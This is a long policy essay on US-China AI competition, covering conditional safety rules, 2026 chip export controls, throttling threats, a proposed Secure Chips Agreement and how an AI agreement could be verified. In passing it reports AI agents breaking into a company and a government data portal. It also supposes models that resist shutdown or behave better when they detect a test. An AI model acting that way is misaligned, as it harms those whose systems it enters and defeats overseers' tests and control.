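When a catastrophe counts as a loss of 400, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and a one-sided American slowdown fails because China does best by racing alone. If American law instead required the United States to match whatever China does, China could no longer race alone. It would have to choose between both countries slowing, worth 50 to it, and both racing, worth −10, so it would do better to slow down. This works only if Beijing believes the law will operate as written and if American officials can quickly see what Chinese laboratories are doing.

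No bill in Congress appears to make a domestic AI safety rule depend on China in this way. The nearest is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill that Burgum and Fetterman attacked. It would forbid exports of chips, computers and other AI hardware to any country without rules comparable to those it would impose at home, so a foreign government could regain access by passing similar laws. According to PolicyRisk, the bill's moratorium on American data centres would end only when a later American law expressly ended it, whatever China did.

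The export condition is also very broad. Its safeguards cover workers and the environment as well as AI safety, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. Few countries have anything comparable, so the ban would probably cut off many American allies along with China. Most lawmakers in both parties have rejected the moratorium.

In climate policy, governments have made their own restraint conditional on action by other countries. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty binding rich countries unless developing countries, including China, also took on commitments in the same period. The Kyoto Protocol contained no such commitments, and the United States never ratified it. Ten years later the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed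 countries made comparable cuts. It never adopted the higher target, but the 20% cut was unconditional, so Europe had a binding policy while it waited for other countries.

### Who would control the trigger?

A rule that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent lets Beijing decide whether American laboratories have to follow it. If Chinese officials do nothing, an American company can keep testing dangerous agents without supervision, even though the people at risk from an escape are mostly the company's own neighbours and customers. Beijing could also pass a strict law that triggers the American one, then quietly exempt its own laboratories.

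If an American rule is suspended whenever the US lead over China becomes too small, one impressive Chinese release could trigger the suspension, even if the model's scores owed a lot to the choice of benchmark. American companies that disliked the rule would have an incentive to say that China had caught up, as journalists did in headlines when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. A Chinese developer could also trigger the suspension unintentionally by releasing a model early.

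Careful drafting can reduce these problems. Congress could make only the limits on the pace of development conditional on China's actions, since those are where a one-sided rule would disadvantage American developers most. Requirements for testing, incident reports and security could stay unconditional, because they are worth having whatever China does. An American agency could judge whether the condition had been met by China's conduct, so that an unenforced Chinese law would not be enough. The limits could stay in force unless the agency published a finding that the American lead had fallen below a set level for, say, six months. The agency would still be open to pressure, but it would have to defend its evidence in public.

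Congress could also attach the condition to foreign companies instead of to its own safety rule, as American banking law already does. Since 1991, a foreign bank that wants to open a branch in the United States has generally had to show that its home authorities supervise its whole business. If they don't, the bank can't open the branch, but the rules for American banks stay the same. A similar AI law would let a Chinese developer sell models in the United States only if an evaluator that American officials trusted had examined how it trained them. If Beijing refused to admit such evaluators, Chinese companies would lose American customers, while the American safety rule would still apply. Like other market-access rules, though, the condition would do little to constrain a developer that gives its weights away.

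### What each kind of rule costs

The table compares rule designs by how much they slow the developers they bind and whether they can also apply to a model trained in China.

| Rule | Cost in speed | Can it apply to a model trained in China? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Very small, mostly staff time | Yes, if the developer sells in the country, though officials cannot easily check what it reports |
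| Embedded evaluators | Small, unless they can halt work | No, unless Beijing admits them |
| Security of model weights | Weeks, at least at the start | No, but it makes American models harder to steal |
| Release delay | Months of sales but little research time | Yes for sales, no for weights published abroad |
| Waiting period before a model helps to build the next | Small now, and larger as AI does more of the research | No |
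| Capability threshold | None if safeguards keep up, no fixed limit if they do not | Only when the developer sells the model |
| One test for every model sold or hosted | The same as a domestic testing rule | Yes, except for copies that people run themselves |

Embedded evaluators look like the most worthwhile measure, but only if they are independent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that bank examiners have power because the government requires banks to admit them. He argues that an evaluator who sits among Anthropic's staff and earns a fifth of their pay will sooner or later apply for a job there. thezvi adds that laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A legal mandate, as in Amodei's November proposal, would give evaluators power similar to that of bank examiners. To address the pay problem, the government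 could choose the evaluators and fund them from a levy on the companies.

Rules on the security of weights are unusual because they can protect more of a country's lead than they lose through delay. If a thief copied an unreleased model, the American lead over that thief would be gone in a day, so a six-week delay to guard against theft is modest by comparison. Companies also have a competitive reason to want such a rule to cover everyone, since Anthropic lost time by postponing while its American rivals kept training.

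A government that treats its lead as a budget can estimate in advance how much of that lead a compute cap will use up. On the Institute for Progress's figures, it is roughly three months for each halving of research compute. The government cannot make the same estimate for a threshold, because the delay depends on how quickly safety research catches up. But a threshold slows only the companies whose safeguards are behind, and it gives the others a reason to invest in safety. If Westover and Sheffield are right that regulators cannot yet judge when safeguards are good enough, a cap is the more defensible rule for now, though a cruder one, because it does not require that judgment.

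Only the rules on sale and hosting apply to both American and Chinese models, and whether they encourage safety depends on how they are written. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, some reports suggested that the Trump administration was considering restricting or banning Chinese models, according to an interview published by Fudan University. A ban based on a developer's nationality gives Chinese companies no reason to make their models safer, because even a safe model would be illegal. If the law instead required every model that an American cloud company hosts to pass the same tests for weapons, cyberattacks and obedience to shutdown orders, a Chinese developer could have its model hosted by passing them.

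## Can export controls bring Chinese developers under equivalent conditions?

Unlike testing every hosted model, export controls can affect how Chinese developers train their models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and American companies design the best ones.

Washington can use that influence in three ways. It can refuse to supply chips, which slows Chinese developers but doesn't require them to follow any safety rules. It can offer access to chips, or threaten to remove it, to get an agreement with Beijing, which would then have to impose limits on its own companies. Or it can attach conditions to export licences, so that a buyer gets chips only by accepting duties set by an American agency. So far the United States has used its controls mainly to deny chips, and its current rules don't tie any sale to the safety of the buyer's models.

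### American chip controls in December 2026

The first broad controls date from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, applies a "presumption of denial" to China for the best chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so it normally refuses licenses for them. Since January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have decided case by case on older chips, up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, if the buyer is in China itself.

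The H200 is a generation old but still useful. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, many of the world's largest AI supercomputers use it, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million. Those chips would equal about 12% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Few of the H200 chips that Washington approved for sale to China reached the mainland, mostly because Beijing restricted imports. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping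 US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia said on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who opposes strict controls, had briefly resigned but returned six days after that announcement, so sales could resume if Beijing allows them.

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries, which the November rule has restricted since November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know it will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Even at their theoretical maximum speed, 750 such chips would need more than four years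 to perform the 10^26 operations at which California's law begins to apply, so any rental to them large enough for frontier training needs a licence.

The rule also covers chips already installed. A data centre that switches to serving Chinese customers above the limit needs permission, and those that already do so must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS will decide these applications case by case. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content. It also now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the recipient is American-owned.

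A legal challenge may overturn parts of the rule. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because it transferred no goods or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such rentals, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule.

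### The case for keeping the controls

Anthropic wants tighter controls and does not propose giving them up for an agreement. In Senate testimony titled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chhabra urged the administration not to allow H200 sales, but it approved them that same month.

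The case rests on how far behind China is in making chips. According to the testimony, the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and were probably produced in about 100 times the volume. Anthropic later cited an analysis estimating that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If that estimate is right, the controls will become more effective over time, and a government that traded away its advantage now would be acting too early.

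Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they go best when the United States has a large lead. Before the May summit in Beijing, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* made a similar case for pressure, arguing that Beijing had little willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments.

The record so far gives this view little support. The United States has had a large compute advantage for four years, but the main result on AI safety is a hotline for reporting incidents. Anthropic could reply that smuggling and distillation kept the American lead in model capability too small to matter. But its plan doesn't explain why Beijing would accept limits that preserve that lead.

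### Throttling and pacing

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China would probably refuse a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI development, to get a deal that binds both sides. Their earlier essay, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), opposed a race and called international collaboration the rational American response to China's advances.

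China might refuse to accept the same slowdown as the United States because its developers would take longer to reach today's American level. For example, if they are seven months behind and both countries agree to work at half speed, reaching that level would take them 14 months instead of seven.

Throttling could add the penalty for racing alone that was missing from the earlier prisoner's dilemma. The threatened loss must exceed what China would gain by refusing, but it need not be ruinous.

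Washington could stop sales of chips like the H200, refuse licences for rented chips, or block exports of chipmaking machines and the maintenance that keeps older ones running. Refusing rentals would work fastest, since the customer loses the computing power at once. Stopping chip sales would hurt Chinese developers fairly soon, because the world's stock of AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year. Blocking machines would take years to have its full effect and would need help from the Netherlands, where ASML makes the most advanced ones.

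With a threat, Beijing knows what it would lose by refusing, but an agreement also has to give China a chance to catch up. The United States could relax the controls as China complied. Alternatively, the agreement could cap how capable models may become, a level China could eventually reach, instead of limiting the speed of development, which would preserve the gap. Either approach would require Americans to accept that their lead might shrink.

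Beijing has good reason to believe the threat. The United States has restricted chips under two presidents, and carrying out the threat may cost it little. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but that Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

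Beijing has less reason to believe the accompanying promise, that the United States would hold back if China agreed. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, which BIS then issued, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split within the government. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes an analyst who expects the Democrats to push for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January. If Beijing expects to be restricted whatever it does, it gains nothing by agreeing to slow down. Congress could make the promise more believable by writing the conditions for relaxing the controls into law, though that is unlikely in its present mood.

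### The Secure Chips Agreement

Access to chips could also depend on a standing rule that applies to every country. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import advanced chips only if an International AI Agency, similar to the body that inspects nuclear sites, had certified its regulation of frontier developers. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would build the system in four phases:

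1. Every advanced chip gets a unique number and an entry in a registry.
2. Records track who holds each chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips themselves.
4. The agreement supports the agency's wider safeguards and monitoring.

The supply of AI chips is easier to control than that of nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that between six and 59 companies make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Those companies are nearly all in the United States or allied countries, so a fairly small group of governments could run the export controls.

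The agreement would treat China and the United States alike, which could help answer the objection to permanent second place. It would also be embarrassing for the United States, which is an importer too, since Taiwan makes most of its advanced AI chips, and which has no federal law for an agency to certify. Congress would have to regulate American developers before American officials could credibly ask the same of China, so the United States could not lead such a scheme while waiting for China to regulate first.

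Belfield accepts that the proposal would be less useful if compute stopped driving progress. A related problem is that reaching a given capability takes less compute over time. If the compute needed halves every two months, as it does by one estimate, a country denied new chips could match today's best models within a year using about one sixty-fourth of the compute. The agreement would then delay the spread of a dangerous capability rather than prevent it.

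### One licence, worked through

An export licence can bind a Chinese company without any agreement between governments. Suppose a Chinese cloud company wants to buy 10,000 H200s and rent half of them to the Hangzhou developer from the earlier example.

Under the January rule, Nvidia applies for the licence, not the buyer. It must show that the sale won't delay American orders, and that the total computing power of the H200s China buys stays within half of what American customers have bought in the same chip. It then passes on the cloud company's promises. The cloud company must not use the chips for military purposes or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It must describe its physical security and how it screens customers. It must also name any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, so it would have to name the Hangzhou developer.

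Because the cloud company rents out its chips, it and its customers also need permission from BIS to transfer model weights trained on those chips to anyone not named in the licence. Read literally, this would stop the Hangzhou developer from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on them, since anybody could then download the weights. BIS probably wrote the clause to keep models away from the Chinese military. Even so, it is a rare American rule that restricts what a laboratory in China does with its own model, and it shows that a licence can reach further than a safety law.

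Checking is much weaker. Before the chips leave the United States, an independent American laboratory tests a sample, only to confirm that they are no more powerful than Nvidia stated. BIS can check the other promises by "any methods it deems appropriate", but in practice its officials can visit a buyer in China only with the cooperation of China's Commerce Ministry. That cooperation could be hard to get. In August the ministry put American compliance-testing companies on a countermeasures list and suspended factory inspections involving American certification bodies, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

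The rule has a procedure for disqualifying a bad testing laboratory but few provisions for a buyer that breaks its commitments. BIS would have to use its general powers to revoke the licence, fine Nvidia if Nvidia was at fault, and put the buyer on the Entity List, which bars most American suppliers from selling to a company without special permission. But the 10,000 chips would still be in China and would still work, so the penalty would matter only to a buyer that wants more American chips later.

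A safety licence would add duties like those in American and European law, such as testing a model for weapons risks before release, reporting serious incidents and giving an outside evaluator access. The table compares how well these duties could be enforced if the chips were sold to China and if they were rented to a Chinese developer abroad.

| | Chips sold to a buyer in China | Chips rented in Malaysia |
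|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chips | The buyer | The data centre's owner |
| Who can inspect them | American officials, if Beijing cooperates | The owner at any time, and officials if the licence and Malaysia allow it |
| Testing before release | Depends on the developer handing over the model | The owner could keep the weights from leaving until testers had finished |
| Response to a breach | Refuse the next shipment | Cut off access the same day |
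| What the developer could do instead | Use the chips it has | Move to smuggled or Chinese chips |

Renting is the better basis for conditions because access continues only while the customer complies. Under the November rule, data centres that serve Chinese companies must now apply for licences, and BIS can attach terms to the licences it grants. But nothing in the rule suggests that BIS plans to ask about safety. Its lawyers would also have to defend conditions on a service that BIS previously advised it did not regulate. And BIS would need people who can evaluate models, though it could borrow them from CAISI.

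### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Developers have little reason to accept strict terms for chips they can get without them. Smuggled chips already provide about a fifth of China's compute by one estimate, and the November rule leaves some room for evasion. A Chinese company could rent slightly less than the limit at each of several data centres. The rule adds together "linked" data centres, which share work over a network, so the company could not lawfully train one large model this way. But it could use separate sites to run experiments, generate training data or serve customers, which would free other chips for training.

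The rule tries to discourage evasion. Chip suppliers must check who owns a data centre's customers, and if the data centre can't provide that information, they must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before selling. The rule also covers intermediaries that train models for a Chinese company. Foreigners who help to evade it could be added to the Entity List or face temporary export bans, and countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Better enforcement would make a conditional licence more attractive, because fewer companies could get chips without one.

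Chinese-made chips are a harder problem over time, because no American licence applies to them. Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 partly to reduce its dependence on American technology, so an offer of more H200s may be worth less to Beijing than to Chinese laboratories. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". A laboratory might gladly sign a safety licence for such chips, but its own government could still block the imports.

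For now, Chinese production is too small to replace American supply, and Huawei cannot meet demand. The November rule may worsen the shortage, because it also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the new restrictions. Safety conditions would have the most force during these years of shortage. If Chinese factories catch up, Washington will lose much of its ability to set terms.

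### Beijing's countermeasures

China can also restrict US access to minerals that chipmakers and weapons makers need. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to American chip controls. Its mineral controls helped push Washington to back down during the 2025 trade war. Trump and Xi then agreed a truce, and China suspended the ban.

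China's Commerce Ministry said that the November rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and that China would "take countermeasures" if the United States insisted on going its own way (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A week later, however, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban. The extension lasts only until January 27, 2027, and the wider trade truce ends on January 10. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) adds that China still requires export licences for the minerals and bans sales to the American military.

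China's response suggests that it prefers to hold off on reimposing rare earth controls while keeping them available as a threat. An economist quoted by The Straits Times thinks that reimposing them would destroy the truce, which Beijing wants to preserve. But the short extension also gives Beijing a chance to act soon after Washington decides how strictly to enforce its rule. If the United States seriously tried to throttle China, it would therefore have to withstand losing some minerals, and its threat will be more credible once other countries can supply them. Those supplies probably won't be ready in time for the 2027 negotiations over AI.

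### Safety as a pretext

Beijing sees American chip controls as a way to hold China back. In June the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing controls "under the pretext of national security", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). After the November rule, the Foreign Ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as reported in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Beijing would probably respond the same way to a demand for safety tests in return for chips.

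The American documents give Beijing grounds for this reading. The stated justification for the January rule is the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and the rule also protects American customers from shortages. It would let a Chinese company buy H200s to train a model that resists being shut down, provided the company kept the military away from it. The November rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the January rule's restrictions and earlier ones, and neither rule sets requirements for how a model behaves.

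A licence could be more persuasive if its only terms were safety rules that American developers also have to meet. For example, Washington could require outside testing of any model trained on more than a certain amount of American compute, whether in Texas or Malaysia, and publish the same pass mark for both. Chinese officials might still call the licence a pretext, but they would find it harder to explain a refusal to Chinese companies, which could compare the terms with those their American rivals face. Like the Secure Chips Agreement, this needs an American law first.

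### Denial and bargaining with the same chips

The United States can't use export controls both to deny China chips and to bargain for restraint. If it withholds chips whatever China does, it can neither threaten to cut them off nor offer them in return for restraint. Trading them would give up whatever lead the denial would have produced.

Suppose the November rule adds six months to a seven-month American lead, as ChinaTalk estimates, while Chinese progress is fully independent of American progress and American developers slow to half speed. If Washington keeps the rule and slows down alone, the lead is still seven months after one year but only one month after two. If Washington instead gives up the rule in exchange for China also slowing to half speed, the lead stays at seven months for as long as both comply. The lead is therefore the same under both policies after one year, and larger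 under the bargain from then on.

This comparison slightly favours denial, since the rule would probably take more than a year to have its full effect. But it leaves out the risk that the agreement collapses. China would then have more chips than under the rule, and the United States would have lost the chance to build a longer lead. The case for a bargain therefore depends on how soon Washington would notice cheating and how quickly it could restore the controls.

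Washington could reduce the conflict by using different controls for different purposes. It could refuse to sell chipmaking machines, because they would help China build an independent supply and could not be taken back, but offer rented compute on conditions, because it can cut off access at short notice. Refusing to sell the machines would make the offer of compute more valuable, since Chinese developers would still need foreign compute. Beijing might reject an arrangement that kept its companies dependent, but it would have to weigh that dependence against their shortage of chips. The licences due by February 17 would be an early chance to try this with a few data centres and one or two Chinese developers.

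## What would an agreement with China need, and could it be checked?

Whether the United States trades chips for restraint or both governments simply promise to slow down, each will want verification, meaning a way to check that the other is keeping its word. The AI agreements the two countries have made so far include no verification and set no limits that would need it.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

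During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the two governments had agreed to set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's State Council used almost the same sentences with "AI" in place of "SI", as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows, although the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the American term.

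Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the dialogue is part of the mechanism they already use for trade negotiations, and that they held the first session during the trade talks before the summit. The dialogue therefore has two powerful leaders who meet often, whereas an earlier US-China dialogue on AI met only once, in Geneva in May 2024. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt talks about AI accidents, and neither man's ministry tests models.

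According to InfoCom, the channel has no announced starting date, and neither government has explained which incidents it covers or what information each must share. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would answer the call. OpenAI's summer accidents are a good test of what counts as an incident. Its agents broke into an American company, and OpenAI has acknowledged that they also got into an Australian government data portal. Nothing published so far shows whether Washington should have told Beijing about either break-in.

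The channel would be most useful if such agents got into a Chinese power grid. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither the American nor the Chinese government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion is not a deliberate attack. A call would help only if the other side answered, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

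The November meetings added a promise about military AI. On November 10, Bessent had said that the two sides expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit, he announced a different agreement, in which Trump and Xi said that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers much more than the 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge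 of military AI*, 2026), and a commander who takes five seconds to approve a target list drawn up by software is, in some sense, taking part in the decision.

The leaders were vaguer still about limits on AI itself. Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed on having at least minimal limits, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). He also told Fox News that the two would work together on reasonable rules (United Daily News, *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通*). Yet that week he told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, 2026, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*). The two governments scheduled the next session of the dialogue for November 27 (United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

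A company in either country could train any model it liked, at any speed, without breaking a word of this.

### From a ban on bioweapons to a pause

Amodei has described four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause in AI development. In between, governments could agree on common tests before release, or on limits to how fast developers improve their models. Agreements that go further require each side to see more of the other's laboratories.

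A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons is the easiest agreement to imagine because the United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which already forbids states from making such weapons, with or without AI. A new agreement would mostly add a duty to stop AI models from helping private groups make them. Each government could check much of this alone by testing the other country's models. American testers can download the weights of Chinese models, as they did with DeepSeek's. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so Washington would have to arrange access for Chinese testers.

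Those tests would not show what a government's own weapons laboratories are doing. The 1972 convention has no inspection body, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Boris Yeltsin later admitted the violation (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The two governments would have less reason to cheat on a ban aimed at terrorism, however, because neither gains anything by letting its companies help terrorists.

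Common tests before release would be harder, because the other side would have to rely on the developer or an outside evaluator. Once a model is on sale, the other side can repeat the test and compare scores. Sharing the tests is also awkward, since a good set of questions about pathogens reveals what its writers consider dangerous. The two governments could avoid that by starting with tests of whether agents obey a shutdown order, which give away few secrets and which Chinese officials may find easier to accept than a slowdown.

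Checking a limit on the speed of AI development would require access to company records. If both countries adopted Amodei's rule that a developer must wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors, an inspector would have to know when the model was finished, which employees and agents were using it, and for what. A cap on research compute would require the same kind of access. Embedded evaluators could check either limit if they had the logs and free access to the offices. China would have to admit them, and the United States would have to let evaluators acceptable to Beijing into San Francisco companies that are trying to protect their model weights from Chinese spies.

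A full pause restrains developers the most, and in one respect it is easier to check than a slowdown, because any large training run is a breach and inspectors don't have to argue about percentages. But the data centres would stay open to serve customers, so inspectors would still have to tell training from ordinary use.

### A nuclear-style inspectorate

An agreement would need an organisation to employ the inspectors. Belfield's proposed International AI Agency, which would certify countries for chip imports, is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would monitor countries and help them share the benefits of AI, just as the IAEA guards against nuclear weapons and promotes nuclear power. Belfield would build it gradually from the existing network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes would first run joint evaluations of frontier models and agree on safeguards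 through international summits. The agency would later monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres.

Belfield argues that frontier AI suits this sort of supervision because it depends on huge, expensive sites and only five to ten companies. Owners of large data centres would report how they use their chips, and inspectors would compare the reports with what they found on site. One technique would let an auditor check chips without learning what they are computing, by sending a cryptographic challenge, a small calculation with a deadline, to chips picked at random. A chip that misses the deadline may be busy with an undeclared training run.

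An AI agency could decide how exact its count of chips must be in the way the IAEA does for nuclear material. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly what a country needs for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium, and its inspectors aim to notice if that much goes missing. For chips, a significant quantity could be the number needed for one frontier training run. At their theoretical maximum speed, about 13,000 H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in three months. If a register missed 1% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the missing chips could carry out 13 such runs at once, or about four if real training needed three times as many chips.

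China's smuggled chips, perhaps a fifth of its compute, would make an accurate register especially awkward. Beijing would have to declare hardware that its companies were not supposed to have, and each declaration could help American prosecutors find the supplier. Washington might have to offer an amnesty for past purchases to get an accurate count.

The nuclear precedent has two other weaknesses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, but not the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China. Those five admit inspectors to some civilian sites voluntarily. An AI agency would have to begin with the kind of country that the IAEA mostly does not inspect. Inspectors can also miss activity that a government does not declare. Iraq passed its routine inspections in the 1980s while secretly working on a bomb, partly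 at a site the inspectors were visiting. After 1991 the IAEA sought powers to inspect places that governments had not declared.

### A halt to the most advanced training

The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted in 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitors runs above 10^22. Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips in one cluster would have to register them and keep them in monitored facilities. With a threshold this low, cheating on an unregistered cluster would be slow, since 16 H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach the ban's limit and fewer chips would need longer.

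The draft would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or that makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on training models across scattered chips. A register of chips would do little to detect such research, so the parties would have to depend on interviews, whistleblowers and their intelligence services.

Finke points out that a ceiling on compute would not freeze capabilities, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained below it. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as fast as the highest estimates suggest, a government would have to lower the ceiling 64-fold in a year to hold models at today's level. Progress under a ceiling would probably be slower than that, since researchers would have less compute for experiments, but the prospect of continued progress is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict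 research as well.

| Agreement | What each side would have to observe | How | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI-assisted bioweapons | Whether released models help with weapons | Testing downloaded weights or purchased access | Unreleased models and state weapons programmes |
| Common tests before release | Whether the model on sale is the one that passed | Outside evaluators, then repeat tests after release | Models that behave better when they detect a test |
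| Limit on the speed of development | How staff, agents and chips divide their time | Embedded evaluators with company logs | Research moved to another site or another company |
| Full pause | Whether any large training run is under way | Chip register, usage reports and inspections | Many small experiments, and undeclared data centres |
| Ceiling on training compute, with a research ban | Almost every cluster of chips, and what researchers work on | All of the above, plus interviews and whistleblowers | New ideas that nobody has yet tried at scale |

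### What arms control could and could not check

Nuclear arms control has included both an informal pause and a treaty. In late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspections. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It tested dozens more that autumn, including the largest ever detonated. A series that large takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing during the pause.

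The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 lasted much longer, partly because it banned only what each side could detect from afar. A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far from the site. But the instruments of the time could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake. American negotiators wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, the Soviet side offered no more than three, and the treaty left underground tests out. Both countries went on to conduct more tests underground than they had in the air.

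The missile treaties had a similar problem. The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to a 1972 agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. Satellites could count silos, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But the agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, which satellites could not see. Over the next few years, both sides fitted their missiles with several warheads each, adding thousands of warheads while staying within the launcher limits.

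Satellites can photograph a large data centre's power lines and cooling equipment, much as they can photograph missile silos, and analysts can estimate its electricity use. The speed of AI research is harder to check, like the number of warheads, because satellites can't see what the chips inside are doing. Some of the most valuable research is even harder to detect, because a better training method may take only a small experiment to find and a few pages to write down.

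Negotiators of the second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, partly avoided this problem by counting every missile of a given type as carrying the largest number of warheads that either side had tested on that type, however many it actually carried. An AI agreement could use a similarly crude rule by counting all the chips in a registered data centre as research chips. Governments would then limit a company's total compute, which inspectors can count, instead of the share it uses for research, which they can barely see. But a company with many customers would lose capacity to serve them. The AI Futures Project's option of leaving about 5% of compute for capability research would preserve that capacity but be very hard to check.

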